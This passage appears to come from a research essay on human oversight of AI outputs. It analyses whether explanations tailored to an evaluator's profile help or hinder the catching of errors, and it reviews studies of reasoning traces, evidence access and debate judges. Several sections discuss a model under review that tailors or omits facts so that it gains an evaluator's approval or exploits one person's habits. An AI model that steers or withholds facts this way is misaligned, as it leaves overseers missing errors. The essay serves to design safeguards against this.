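They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. People may therefore benefit from an explanation even when its content is arbitrary, which is a good reason to include a borrowed profile. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and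 1 percentage points. Researchers could have calculated before the experiment that most of these explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected.

The same approach can show when tailoring is worthwhile. In the earlier hypothetical, 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong. With untailored explanations, the evaluator missed 20 errors and needlessly rejected 190 outputs. With tailored ones, she missed 30 errors and needlessly rejected 95 outputs. The table gives the total harm if each needless rejection counts as 1.

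| Policy | Missed error costs 5 | Missed error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | 250 | 1,000 |
| Reject everything unread | 950 | 950 |
| Evaluator with untailored explanations | 290 | 590 |
| Evaluator with tailored explanations | 245 | 695 |

Tailoring helps overall if a missed error is less than 9.5 times as bad as a needless rejection. But when a missed error is 5 times as bad, even the evaluator with tailored explanations does barely better than if she approved everything unread. Comparing her only with her own earlier performance would hide this.

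The human-complementary value also makes the idea of gap-filling more precise. The statistician's verdicts probably already reflect problems with missing data, so a sentence about those problems adds little for him, while the lawyer's verdicts don't reflect them. A company could look at her past verdicts on reports later found to be faulty, and give her the kind of fact that would have improved those verdicts most. This requires a record of which reports were wrong, and she may still ignore a fact that would have helped an ideal reader.

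### Rating each claim

A verdict on a whole report doesn't show which part convinced the evaluator. One proposal for debates between AI systems is to have the judge rate the truth of every claim, and her confidence in that rating, before choosing a winner. Researchers could then use how often she accepts true and false claims to calculate d′, which measures how well she tells them apart. They could also calculate meta-d′, which measures how well her confidence separates her correct ratings from her mistakes. If meta-d′ is less than half of d′, her confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

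The full proposal adds a model, trained on data from classic psychology experiments, that would estimate how likely each claim is to exploit a common bias. It would withhold risky claims or prompt the judge to look at them again. Nobody has shown that a model can reliably identify such claims in ordinary prose, and one that flagged too many would keep good arguments from the judge.

To test tailoring, researchers could compare how well the lawyer tells true claims from false ones in law and in data. They would need many claims, because with 50 true and 50 false ones, an estimated d′ of 1.1 has a standard error of about 0.27, and only a large difference between law and data would be detectable.

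Omissions are harder to test for because the lawyer has no claim about incomplete files to rate. She could rate every statement about the law correctly and still miss the omission. Researchers could ask her to rate the claim that the figures cover everyone who took the test, but this would draw her attention to the gap they are trying to study.

### Reasons for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a similar experiment, but without tailoring. Its 125 participants had finished high school and judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not easily solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct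 verdict. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random.

One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the full reasoning trace, the text that R1 writes before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. Two more groups saw explanations by another model, DeepSeek V3, which argued that the answer was correct in one group and gave reasons for and against it in the other. In the table, "false trust" is the share of approved answers that were wrong. The last two columns show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the first two columns.

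| Explanation | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

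Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that giving reasons for and against was the only approach that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with no explanation, the summary also led people to approve more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The full trace produced slightly higher sensitivity than reasons for and against. Those two differed more clearly in criterion, since people who saw the trace were more willing to approve answers in general.

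All of these differences may be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests for them, and each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, roughly the size of the drop. An experiment this small can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

Before seeing each answer, participants said how familiar they were with the problem. The table shows their accuracy, with false trust in brackets.

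| Explanation | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Reasons for | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Reasons for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

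People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation or a summary, and worst with reasons for and against. Those who might have solved the problem did best with reasons for and against. Those who could not solve it did slightly better with the full trace. Some of these groups may be tiny, since 61.5% and 76.9% match 8 and 10 correct verdicts out of 13. If a larger study found the same pattern, it would support choosing the type of explanation according to how well the reader knows the particular problem, which the lawyer's profession would indicate only roughly.

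Participants' opinions would be a poor basis for choosing which explanation to show. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for reasons for and against and 56.5% for the full trace. They approved 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). A system that learned from each evaluator's helpfulness ratings would tend to give her arguments for its own answer.

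Reasons against an answer can also be too vague to help. In one of the paper's examples, the reasons given against a correct answer were mistakes someone might make in the calculation, such as a sign error. A model asked to argue against the aptitude-test report might similarly warn that samples can be biased, without mentioning the 400 missing applicants.

### The same evidence for everyone

Evaluators can check an explanation against the evidence if they have it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use each verdict or say that it needed more research, and everyone could open the two documents the system had relied on. One group also read an explanation of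 the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, and d′ works out at about 1.0 in all three groups. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, explanations led people to follow more wrong predictions. Easy access to the evidence may explain why the results differ, but Warren and colleagues had no group without that access. Each of their groups also judged only about 280 wrong verdicts, so the study could have missed a modest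 effect.

Access to the evidence has to be easy. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources, whereas only three of their own participants never opened a document. But participants with a written explanation opened fewer documents, and those who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less often in their decisions. This is a concern for tailoring because it increased trust in Yang and colleagues' recidivism task. If a tailored explanation satisfies the lawyer, she may not open the data notes even when they are one click away.

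The study also gave people two short documents relevant to the claim. The lawyer might get hundreds of pages, and somebody would have to select the important ones. If the system selects them using her profile, it can leave out the data notes, just as it left them out of the explanation. The selection should therefore be the same for every evaluator.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026), who co-authored this study, notes that the evidence may have compensated for weaknesses in the explanations. Sun recommends varying the quality and availability of evidence, including people with different expertise, and testing whether explanations help them identify wrong outputs. This last test is particularly important because Sun also calls for explanations that adapt to users' questions and expertise.

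### Fixing the reasons and showing the changes

A company could let a system adapt its wording to the evaluator while giving everyone the same reasons, so that a profile could not determine which facts an evaluator sees. The lawyer would get simpler statistical terms than the statistician, but both would read about the incomplete files if the shared reasons included them.

Nobody has compared this arrangement with unrestricted tailoring. The arrangement makes explanations longer, because each reader also gets reasons meant for others, and no reader sees a fact that was left off the shared list. Fixing the order as well would prevent the system from putting awkward facts last, but it would give up the large gain in comprehension that Munduku found from a personal order.

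Keeping to fixed reasons may also make an explanation less appealing. Sun describes a fact-checking system that first identifies passages where pieces of evidence agree or conflict, then uses those passages to explain its uncertainty. The version that followed the passages more closely reflected the model's uncertainty more faithfully, but people rated a looser version as more helpful. A company that selects explanations by their ratings may gradually drop the fixed reasons.

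Another safeguard is to show the evaluator the untailored explanation and the profile the system used. The lawyer could then correct a wrong guess about her and see what the system had left out. People say they want disclosure, but warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-tailored adverts, and many evaluators would not read a second explanation after a satisfying first one. A short list of facts that other readers received and she did not would be quicker to read, and it would include the incomplete files. This seems the most promising form of disclosure, but it works only if at least one version contains the missing fact.

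### Filling gaps and sharing explanations

A company could also use profiles to add information that an evaluator tends to overlook. This addresses the lawyer's blind spot most directly, but the evidence for it is mainly theoretical, and a list of extra questions to research did not improve accuracy in the *Confirmation bias* study. Adding facts is safer than replacing them, because a mistake in the profile then wastes some of the lawyer's time but doesn't hide anything from her.

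Evaluators could instead read each other's explanations. If the lawyer read the statistician's version, she would learn about the incomplete files even if nobody had predicted that she needed to. In the earlier calculation with three reviewers and perfect checks, reviewers given matching explanations could never raise the two objections needed to stop a report. If all three read and acted on all three explanations, each would check nine of the ten aspects, and the panel would have a 0.90 probability of stopping a flawed report.

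Showing every reviewer all three explanations triples the reading, and the lawyer may not understand an explanation meant for a statistician. Reviewers could also copy each other's verdicts. To limit this, each should record a verdict before reading the other explanations and then be free to change it. The company could use the first verdicts to find out which errors each person misses on her own.

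### Hiding the evaluator from the model

A model under review cannot tailor its explanation to an evaluator it has no information about. Experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that withholding this information has a modest benefit, since a one-paragraph profile increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Hiding evaluators' identities during training also makes it harder for a model to gain approval by exploiting one person's habits. But it does not protect against errors that most evaluators miss, and the model can still infer things about an evaluator from her questions.

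The main drawback is that the lawyer understands less, because she loses the simpler definitions as well. The model under review could write one explanation for an unknown reader, and a separate system that gains nothing from the lawyer's approval could then adapt it for her and restore those definitions.

Having a separate model write the explanations is not enough by itself. In a study by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 argued for answers given by DeepSeek R1, and people approved more wrong answers with these arguments than with any other type of explanation. The difference could be chance, but the researchers had instructed V3 to explain why each answer was correct, so it argued for R1's answers even when they were wrong. A system that tailors explanations needs a neutral task. It also needs access to the original data, because otherwise it can only rephrase what the first model included.

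Developers could reward the second system when evaluators reach the right verdict on reports with planted errors. Its reward would then depend on evaluators rejecting errors as well as approving good work. This would be expensive, because developers would need a steady supply of realistic errors. The system might also learn to recognise signs that an error was planted and warn evaluators about those reports, without helping them find other errors.

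### When is tailoring legitimate?

One possible test is to tell the reader about the tailoring and check whether it still has its effect. Manipulation often depends on concealment, but a clear definition of the margin of error should still help the lawyer after she learns why the system included it. Telling her also respects her right to know how the system is trying to influence her. The test is easy to run because it requires only a disclosure and a comparison, and it works even for questions of opinion that have no right answer.

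However, some harmful effects persist after disclosure. The personality-tailored adverts would pass the test because they still persuaded people who had been warned. The lawyer's explanation might pass too, because learning that the system had written it for a lawyer would not tell her about the missing applicants.

Disclosure can also undermine helpful tailoring. If the lawyer learns that the system considers her weak at statistics, she may feel insulted and ignore a useful paragraph on the sample. The result depends on how much the system discloses. If it told her exactly which facts it had left out, the harmful effect might disappear, but the disclosure would then be supplying facts that a better explanation would have included.

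A second test is whether evaluators approve more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones than they would with an untailored explanation. Tailoring that only makes evaluators more willing to approve outputs would fail this test.

Requiring tailoring to reduce missed errors can be too strict. Tailoring that halves the reading time without changing any verdict would fail this test, although it does no harm. An explanation that helps people recognise good reports but has no effect on missed errors would also fail. A fairer test would require that missed errors not rise and that at least one other outcome improve. Researchers would need a large sample to rule out a rise in missed errors.

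Tailoring can also pass the second test when it should fail. Suppose it reduces the share of legal errors the lawyer misses from 40% to 10%, but raises the share of data errors she misses from 40% to 60%. If the two kinds are equally common, her overall miss rate falls from 40% to 35%, so the tailoring passes even though she misses more data errors. Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing each kind of error separately, but only for the kinds they think to plant.

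Verdicts may also improve because the explanations steer evaluators. A system like Li and Yin's, which adjusts explanations to lead people to the verdict it predicts is correct, would pass the second test, but only while its estimates of which outputs are wrong remain good.

The planted-error test should count for more than the disclosure test, because tailoring that passes the disclosure test but makes evaluators miss more errors defeats the purpose of having evaluators. Disclosure is still worth requiring, since it lets evaluators correct their profiles and object to being steered. A company could combine the two by telling evaluators about the tailoring before running the planted-error experiment, then checking the results for each kind of error separately.
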